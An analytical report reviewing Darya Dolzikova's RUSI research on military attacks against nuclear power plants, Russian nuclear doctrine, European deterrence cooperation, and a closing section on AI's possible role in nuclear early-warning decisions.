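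Chornobyl has weaker protection at a spent fuel pool that has no reinforced building around it, and at the steel and concrete cover over the reactor that exploded in 1986. In February 2025 a drone severely damaged this cover, according to BESA Center's *The Nuclear Dimensions of the War in Ukraine*. Drones had also hit a reactor building at Zaporizhzhia in April 2024. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025), from the Vienna research institute VCDNP, noted that strikes there had not released any radioactivity. Artillery was the main threat when Dolzikova and Watling were writing, but their judgement about the strength of the reactor buildings has held up against drones so far.

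RUSI's *Threats to nuclear safety and security in Ukraine* describes a proposed demilitarised zone of 1 km around nuclear plants, which should make accidental strikes less likely while letting armies continue to operate nearby. The zone would do little for power lines that run far beyond it, so the proposal also includes special protected status for a plant's critical safety systems. Russia might deliberately cause a radiation release to disrupt a Ukrainian offensive. To deter this, RUSI's *Dangerous Targets* page recommends that other governments warn Moscow that they would respond with more support for Ukraine's war effort.

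### The 2025 study

In *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, published by RUSI in April 2025 with funding from the Stanton Foundation, Dolzikova examines why armies attack nuclear sites. She reviewed historical cases and did fieldwork in Ukraine in July and August 2024. Between July and November that year, she interviewed more than 30 experts and practitioners, including soldiers, officials, plant operators and specialists in radiation medicine.

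She found the interviewees through her professional networks and did not look for Russian or Chinese ones because she expected to fail. Her account of Russian motives at Zaporizhzhia therefore relies on public statements, policy documents and what Russian forces did. She also left out sabotage, cyber attacks, assassinations and attacks by non-state groups, saying that they work differently and need separate study. The narrower scope makes the subject manageable, but it separates air strikes from the covert operations that sometimes accompany them.

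The study describes five contexts in which a state might use force: counterproliferation, energy disruption, area denial, coercion or escalation, and the capture of a site that an army comes across during a wider operation. Dolzikova notes that a single attack may have several motives.

### Osirak and Al-Kibar

A state may carry out a counterproliferation strike to destroy a facility that the other side needs for a nuclear weapon, or to show that it is prepared to strike again. *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (Dolzikova, 2025) draws on a statistical study of decisions to attack by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, who found that states attacked mainly because they felt threatened by the programme. The risk of retaliation or diplomatic condemnation had no statistically significant effect.

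Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 fits this pattern. Israeli leaders expected a diplomatic backlash but thought that diplomacy with Iraq had failed. Iraq was also about to load the reactor with fuel, after which an attack would have put many more people at risk. In 2007 Israel bombed another reactor, at Al-Kibar in Syria.

Dolzikova calls the common view that both attacks were successes "a misguided reading of the facts". She cites figures from Bennett Ramberg, who has written on nuclear plants as military targets, to show that Iraq had committed 400 scientists and $400 million to its programme before it was attacked, and later increased this to 7,000 staff and $10 billion. The Soviet KGB reportedly taught Iraq to disguise and disperse its facilities. The programme ended only after American bombing in the 1991 Gulf War, followed by inspections by officials with the authority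 to destroy nuclear material.

The opposing view is that Israel destroyed the reactor at the last moment it could safely do so, and that Iraq still had no nuclear weapon ten years later. The programme's growth after 1981 suggests that the attack failed to change Saddam Hussein's mind and that the work became harder to find. But it does not refute the opposing view, because nobody knows how far Iraq would have got with a working reactor.

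Dolzikova's argument is weaker for Al-Kibar. She accepts that the strike seems to have ended Syria's efforts, but she also cites reports that Syria may have considered rebuilding the reactor, and Israel's assassination in 2008 of the general who had overseen its construction. The killing may mean that Israel doubted the bombing was enough, but it does not show that the bombing failed.

Dolzikova concludes that force alone is better at delaying a nuclear programme than at ending it. Iraq's case supports this, while Syria's looks like an exception. Iran's programme is large and partly buried, which makes it more like Iraq's after 1981 than Syria's.

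### Electricity, contamination and threats

A nuclear power plant concentrates a lot of a country's electricity supply in one place. Zaporizhzhia had a capacity of 5.7 gigawatts (GW), and Russian forces captured it in less than a day. By some accounts Ukraine had lost 25.5 GW of capacity by summer 2024, nearly a quarter of it from this plant. Dolzikova thinks Russia captured the plant partly to deprive Ukraine of the electricity and eventually use it itself. She found no other attack on a nuclear site with energy as a key motive. But NATO bombed Serbia's electricity system in 1999, and Russian plans from 2013 and 2014 for a possible war with Japan and South Korea included nuclear power plants as targets.

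An army that only wants to cut off electricity has little reason to hit the reactor. Power lines, substations and pumps are easier to damage, and lines and substations are cheaper for an occupier to repair than a power station. Attacking these targets is still dangerous, as the outages at Zaporizhzhia show, though commanders may think it is safe.

An attacker might also want to release radioactive material to make an area hard for enemy troops to cross. Dolzikova found no case of this but included it because some of the experts considered it possible. Her closest comparison is deliberate flooding, as when China breached a Yellow River dam in 1938 to slow the Japanese army. She doubts that contamination would be worth the trouble, since mines would block the enemy with less risk. Modern armies can operate on contaminated ground if the mission is important enough, and the wind may carry the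 material over the attacker's own troops or into a third country.

Threatening to strike a nuclear plant can be useful to a state even if it never does so. During fighting in 2020, Azerbaijan's defence ministry warned that its missiles could hit Armenia's Metsamor nuclear power plant, apparently to deter Armenia from escalating. Dolzikova suggests that states may see such an attack as a "half-step" between conventional and nuclear war. It would be a poor substitute for a nuclear weapon, because the plant's location is fixed and nobody can control where the radiation goes. It would also lack the fireball and blast of a nuclear explosion.

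She developed this part of the study in a May 2026 essay, *Reducing the Coercive Salience of Military Threats Against Civilian Nuclear Infrastructure*, published in a collection by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear security. She had given a talk on the wider subject in April, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (2026).

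In the essay, Dolzikova distinguishes threats by their audience. A state may try to frighten the enemy's government directly, or frighten the public so that it puts pressure on the government. It may also try to discourage other countries from sending military aid. A government can also exaggerate the danger to its own plants to draw an ally into a conflict. Even a bluff is risky, because a drone sent towards a reactor building to make a threat convincing could cause a real accident.

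Dolzikova uses two accidents to argue that a panicked response can itself overwhelm medical services and cost lives. After an accident with radioactive material in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, more than 112,000 people sought help, although only about 260 appear to have been contaminated. At Fukushima, more than 50 hospital patients reportedly died during or soon after the evacuation.

Dolzikova has called Russia's behaviour at Zaporizhzhia nuclear blackmail, and thinks it may have been meant to deter Ukraine from retaking the plant. Ukraine has not retaken it, but the difficulty of a military assault could also explain that. She says that both the intention behind threats against nuclear plants and their effect are hard to establish, and she does not show that such a threat has ever made a government give in.

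Armies sometimes capture a nuclear site simply because it is in their way. Dolzikova's main example is Chornobyl, which produced no electricity and lay on the Russian route from Belarus to Kyiv. Russian soldiers dug trenches in contaminated soil there, which suggests they did not understand the danger. In 2023, however, she and Watling had concluded that Moscow had long planned to seize the site, and that Russian forces set up a command post beside the plant to use it as a shield. Chornobyl may therefore belong in more than one of her categories. Whatever the motive, an army that captures a nuclear site needs specialists to keep it safe, and most armies have few of them.

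### Protection and its costs

Additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions restrict attacks on nuclear power plants. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they exchange lists of these sites every year. Dolzikova sees little chance of similar agreements between Russia and Ukraine or in the Middle East. She also expects governments to resist a broader ban, because some want to keep the option of attacking a weapons programme. She therefore recommends war games, clearer guidance on how commanders should apply the existing rules, and public condemnation of states that break them.

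The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* argues that the sites will remain vulnerable until states create a comprehensive and enforceable legal framework. This would help if states agreed to it, but those most likely to attack have less reason than others to accept it.

Dolzikova's confidence in Western restraint now looks misplaced. Military and defence experts repeatedly told her that Western forces would not attack nuclear facilities, which she found reassuring. Less than two months after her study appeared, the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. One of her interviews had already given evidence against that confidence. David Deptula, who planned the American air attacks on Iraq in 1991, told her that the risk of spreading radioactive material had been a factor in choosing targets. Planners considered the risk low at the Al-Tuwaitha nuclear complex because a large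 bank of sand surrounded it, so the bombing went ahead.

The sand, put there for protection, made the attack easier to justify. Dolzikova worries that stronger reactor buildings could have the same effect, for example by persuading an army that it can safely use drones to force a reactor to shut down. She still thinks physical defences are worth considering where the threat is serious, and that they should cover power and water supplies as well as reactors. Ukraine has put sandbags and netting around electrical equipment and built concrete walls against missiles. The larger structures are expensive and slow to build, and Russia can see and destroy them before they are finished, so a country would do better to build them before a war.

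Air defence has similar problems. Ukrainian plant operators and policymakers repeatedly told Dolzikova that they needed more Patriots, American systems that shoot down missiles. These are scarce, and cities and military bases need them too. No single system can deal with everything from small drones to ballistic missiles. An enemy who fires at launchers and crews near a plant may also hit the plant, or may claim that it has become a military position and lost its legal protection. Dolzikova considers this claim legally wrong if an attack would seriously harm civilians, but she does not expect the law to stop a determined attacker.

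Another option is to replace large plants with small modular reactors, which generate less than 300 MW each. Matching Zaporizhzhia's output would take about 20 of them. If they were spread around the country, an attacker would have to hit many sites to cut off the electricity, and each reactor would be easier to protect or bury than a large plant. But an attacker who wanted to spread contamination or fear would need to hit only one, and would have more to choose from. An invading army would also be more likely to come across a reactor by chance.

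Some reactor designs can cool themselves without electricity, which would remove the main weakness at Zaporizhzhia. In *When Nuclear Plants Become Military Targets*, Sokolski (2025) doubts that such improvements are enough, because soldiers rather than safety engineers make the decisions in a war.

Her last proposal is to prepare the public, which she thinks would be most useful against threats and attacks on the electricity supply. People should know that after most accidents they only need to stay indoors and close the windows, and that they should not flee or take medicine without advice. In the NTI essay she points to Finland, which encourages households to keep enough supplies for 72 hours and has held national preparedness exercises since the 1970s. Preparing the public costs much less than air defence, but too much publicity in a country at low risk could create the anxiety it is meant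 to prevent. She also wants politicians and journalists to stop comparing Zaporizhzhia with the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, because the comparison is inaccurate and makes Russia's threats more effective.

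## Nuclear deterrence, emerging technology and AI

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. In her work on nuclear power plants, Dolzikova considered governments that threaten a radiation release to get their way. Since 2025 she has also written about nuclear weapons themselves, especially Russia's, and about how far British and French weapons could protect the rest of Europe.

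Strategic stability exists when nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. It requires each side to have a secure second strike, the ability to do unacceptable damage in return even after losing many of its weapons to a surprise attack. A counterforce attack is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. Substrategic nuclear weapons have a shorter range or a lower yield than those the United States and Russia aim at each other's homelands, and a state could use them in a region or on a battlefield. Russia has many more of them than NATO.

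### Russia's options for limited nuclear use

*The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025) examines whether Russia could still fire a few nuclear weapons to make NATO back down in a European war. Sidharth Kaushal, a sea power specialist at RUSI, is the lead author, and the US European Command's Russia Strategic Initiative funded the research.

Russian military writers describe this kind of attack as inflicting a measured dose of damage, which should be more than the enemy is willing to bear but not enough to start an all-out nuclear war. The idea appeals to a state that doubts its conventional forces would win a war whose stakes are too small to justify mutual destruction. Russia has had such doubts since the 1990s, and in a 1999 exercise its forces simulated nuclear strikes on NATO military targets. But limited nuclear use also requires both sides to have a secure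 second-strike capability, and the two authors think Russia has become less sure of its own.

Moscow had worried about this since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 (the paper gives the year as 2004). The worry grew from about 2017, as the first Trump administration worked on a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles and left the treaty that banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. A new fuze could also let about 800 existing submarine warheads destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, as about 400 higher-yield warheads already could.

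Conventional missiles might add to the threat by hitting radars and command posts first. Both are part of Russia's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures it uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. A ballistic missile or hypersonic glide vehicle could reach Moscow from eastern Germany in about five minutes. A. G. Semyonov, a former Russian missile commander, has written that the command system needs at least seven minutes to respond. Damage to command posts would slow it further. Russia's backup system, Perimeter, took up to 40 minutes in the early 2000s, and Kaushal and Dolzikova think that even ten minutes could be too slow.

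If Russia fired one small nuclear weapon in these circumstances, an American president who believed that a large strike could destroy most of Russia's arsenal might order that strike at once. Russia could guard against this by putting its forces on high alert, but that might look like preparation for a major attack.

In 2020 Russia published a nuclear policy that omitted earlier language on flexible use and made the launch of a ballistic missile against Russia grounds for nuclear retaliation. Kaushal and Dolzikova call this "essentially a hair trigger posture". This posture might deter an American missile strike, but it makes it harder for Russia to claim that its own limited strike would stay limited.

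Russia's fear may be exaggerated. The authors estimate that Dark Eagle, an American hypersonic missile, could penetrate about 15 metres of concrete, while Russian silos typically have 30 metres. Russian officials have nevertheless told American officials that such weapons threaten Russia's silos. China's growing arsenal does not seem to have reassured them either. Some Russian officers worry that it gives the United States a reason to put more missiles in the Pacific, where they could also threaten Russia.

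### What missile defence changes

Air defences make a measured strike harder. In February and March 2022 Russia fired between five and nine missiles at each of three Ukrainian airbases, with mixed results. Ukraine later received Western air defence systems, and its forces claim to have intercepted about 67% of Russia's main types of cruise missile. At that rate, Russia would have to fire about three missiles for each one it expected to get through.

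Near certainty would take more. If each missile has a 33% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n missiles arrives is:

1 − 0.67ⁿ

If a defence let a third of missiles through, Russia would need to fire eight for a 95% chance that at least one arrived. But there would then be about an 80% chance that two or more arrived. A planner who wanted exactly one nuclear explosion could not count on getting it, and NATO would see eight missiles coming. This calculation ignores decoys and the possibility of overwhelming the defence, and Ukraine's interception figures may be too high. Even so, such a defence could spoil a carefully limited attack.

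Russia might also run out of launchers before it ran out of warheads. A 2019 assessment counted about 138 platforms that could fire long-range missiles at land targets, with bombers and ships carrying much of the firepower. Russia's Black Sea Fleet has since lost a third of its ships, and Ukraine has damaged strategic bombers on the ground. In a war with NATO, Russia could expect to lose more of these platforms the longer the fighting stayed conventional.

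Kaushal and Dolzikova conclude that better European air defences and long-range missiles could make Russian nuclear threats less useful before a war, because Russia could not be confident of making a small strike and stopping there. If a war started, the same weapons would give Russia reasons to use nuclear weapons early and in large numbers, before it lost its launchers or its ability to launch a second strike. They call this the stability–instability paradox, a term that more often refers to the idea that secure nuclear deterrence makes smaller wars more likely.

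The argument relies heavily on inference. The authors read Russian policy documents and military journals, and interviewed former American officials and others. They found many more articles about counterforce after 2020, but no direct Russian statement that limited nuclear options had lost credibility. Colonel General Karakaev, who commands Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, dismisses the idea that an enemy could disarm Russia.

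New weapons could also restore Russia's confidence. Its Oreshnik missile could probably penetrate most European defences, but at launch it may look like an intercontinental missile, a serious drawback in a limited strike. The S-500 air defence system might protect Russia against some American missiles. Europe has very few of the air defence systems that worked well in Ukraine.

The most questionable part of the paper is Kaushal and Dolzikova's suggestion that NATO could explicitly tie European air defences and long-range missiles to a policy of damage limitation, which means destroying enemy nuclear weapons before launch or in flight. They accept that this would make a war harder to control. It would also deliberately increase the fear that they say led Russia to adopt its hair-trigger posture.

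Kaushal wrote about the subject again in October 2026, without Dolzikova, in RUSI's *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement*. He expects Russia to put more emphasis on early strikes, silo-based missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and less on mobile launchers and submarines. If he is right, the danger of early nuclear use deserves more weight than it received in 2025.

### The end of New START

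New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. In BBC News' *Fears of new arms race as US-Russia nuclear weapons treaty expires*, Dolzikova called its expiry "concerning, because there are drivers on both sides to expand their strategic capabilities". She said Russia appeared to have some concerns about getting through American air defences. She also thought expanding military capabilities would "only make it harder" to agree a new treaty, and spoke of the "growing salience of nuclear weapons".

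In the article, the BBC itself describes new Russian weapons, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered "undersea autonomous torpedo" with a nuclear warhead, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In the doctrine paper, Kaushal and Dolzikova treat Poseidon as insurance against a first strike and do not discuss its autonomy.

Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents had agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such an agreement is much weaker than a treaty with limits and inspections.

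### French weapons and European allies

Extended deterrence is a promise to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an ally is attacked. It is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own territory, because the protector could lose its own cities by keeping the promise. European governments have relied on such a promise from the United States, and many now doubt it.

President Macron responded in March 2026 with what he called forward deterrence. France would increase its number of warheads and invite allies to take part in nuclear exercises. In a crisis it could temporarily station its nuclear-capable aircraft in other European countries, with or without nuclear weapons. France alone would still decide whether to use its nuclear weapons.

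Dolzikova and Héloïse Fayet, a French specialist in nuclear deterrence, welcomed the plan in RUSI's *Macron Offers a Promising Vision for Nuclear Deterrence in Europe*. They reasoned that Russia would probably attack French aircraft in an allied country early in a war, which would justify a French response. The aircraft would therefore act as a tripwire, giving Russia more reason to believe that France would join the war.

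But a tripwire is only useful if France has a believable next step. Dolzikova and Fayet thought that Russia might use a limited nuclear strike to save its forces from defeat, keep the United States out of a war or force a settlement. Neither France nor Britain has non-strategic nuclear weapons to respond with, and Russia may not believe that either would respond with a high-yield one. Dolzikova and Fayet want other European countries to fill the gap with early warning systems, air defences and long-range conventional missiles, though the main European projects for these are at an early stage or delayed. They also accept that French and British weapons cannot replace the American guarantee.

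### British-German cooperation

In August 2026 The Telegraph reported that Germany was considering helping to pay for Britain's nuclear deterrent. The German government denied that talks on this were taking place. The following month, in RUSI's *British–German Nuclear Cooperation*, Dolzikova and Kaushal argued against direct funding but acknowledged its appeal. Britain plans to spend more than £63 billion over four years on its wider nuclear programme, which includes conventionally armed submarines. The programme took 18% of the defence budget in 2024–25 and could reach 25% within a few years.

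They were concerned that Germany would expect a say in the programme it was funding, and that a future German government or parliament could stop the money, but they did not think that paying would give Germany a veto over the use of British weapons. Britain already depends on the United States for its Trident missiles, and depending on Germany for funding would give critics another reason to doubt that the British deterrent is independent.

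An article in Defense News (2025) argues that German co-financing is possible in principle if legally binding agreements set out what each side gives and receives. Such an agreement might make the funding more secure, a possibility that Dolzikova and Kaushal do not discuss. It would not remove their concern about consultation, since Germany would presumably want the agreement to include it.

Dolzikova and Kaushal would prefer Britain and Germany to work on conventional missiles with a range of over 2,000 km, which the two countries are already developing. If Russia used a small nuclear weapon, Europe could respond by destroying launchers and bases for Russia's substrategic weapons without using nuclear weapons itself. Russia would then have to choose between stopping and escalating to a level at which British or French nuclear use became plausible. They also suggest fitting German submarines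 with cruise missiles, which would give Russia very little warning if fired from the Baltic.

The main objection comes from Kaushal and Dolzikova's own earlier work. Russian planners already fear missiles that can hit nuclear forces at short notice, and might mistake a measured response for the start of an attack on the whole arsenal. The two had also pointed out that Russia's 2024 nuclear policy treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which would include a German strike with British help.

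Dolzikova and Kaushal recognise the danger and want NATO to avoid targets that are too important to Russia's nuclear forces. They also propose a British-German group to develop common rules for controlling and using these missiles. Such rules could make NATO's decisions more careful, but Russian commanders would still have to guess NATO's intentions within minutes.

### Operation Rummy

On 20–21 October 2026 British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales from Saint-Dizier, in north-eastern France, to the Mediterranean for a simulated long-range nuclear strike. This was the first joint Franco-British nuclear air exercise. The two countries had promised closer nuclear cooperation in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, but before October 2026 British officials had only attended a French exercise.

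Dolzikova argues in RUSI's *Operation Rummy* that the escort matters because it is dangerous. In a real attack, Britain would be helping France carry out a nuclear strike, and Russia could retaliate against Britain. By practising the role, Britain showed that it could do the job and might be willing to accept the risk. She also argues that the Royal Air Force, which is preparing to carry American B61 nuclear bombs for NATO, could learn from French experience in training crews and dividing aircraft between nuclear and conventional work.

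The exercise may suggest more cooperation than France would accept in a war. France insists on the independence of its nuclear forces, and Dolzikova acknowledges that it might not want to rely on foreign escorts in a real mission. She also thinks that France's wish not to appear to compete with the American guarantee will make it harder to combine the separate nuclear talks it holds with European allies, including Germany, Poland, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands.

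Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, warned in July 2025, well before the exercise, that Moscow would take the "aggregate potential" of the British and French arsenals into account in its planning, according to War on the Rocks. This is some evidence that Russia takes the cooperation seriously, though not that the cooperation deters it.

### AI and nuclear decisions

Dolzikova's main writing on deterrence does not address AI. The doctrine paper does not discuss AI, autonomous weapons or cyber attacks, and her commentaries on Macron's speech and on British-German cooperation do not mention AI. Her profiles at RUSI and the European Leadership Network do not list it among her interests.

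The doctrine paper comes closest to the subject in its discussion of warning times. It also mentions computing once, in passing. A former American defence official told its authors about unofficial talks in which Chinese military officials listed "processing power" among the signs that the United States was getting better at targeting Russian nuclear forces. This is second-hand evidence of what Chinese officials thought, not evidence of Dolzikova's views on AI.

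Luba Zatsepina, who has written about AI in nuclear decisions, used to work in the same RUSI programme as Dolzikova. She was a research analyst there until the end of 2021 and worked on Russian strategic culture, according to RUSI's *Dr Luba Zatsepina*.

Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) examined the wider problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). AI could analyse satellite and radar data faster than people can, giving leaders more time. But a warning system would have no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from and might misread something unusual. Officers with only minutes to decide might also trust its recommendation too readily. AI could also help an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines, which would weaken a country's second strike. A government that feared this might put its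 forces on higher alert even before the technology worked.

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. This should stop a machine from launching a weapon by itself, but a person could still approve a mistaken recommendation.

The risk would be greatest where warning times are shortest, as they are for Moscow in the doctrine paper. Faster analysis might give Russian commanders time to check an alarm, or it might lead them to launch sooner. This link between AI and Russian warning times is an inference from the paper, and Dolzikova does not make it there herself.
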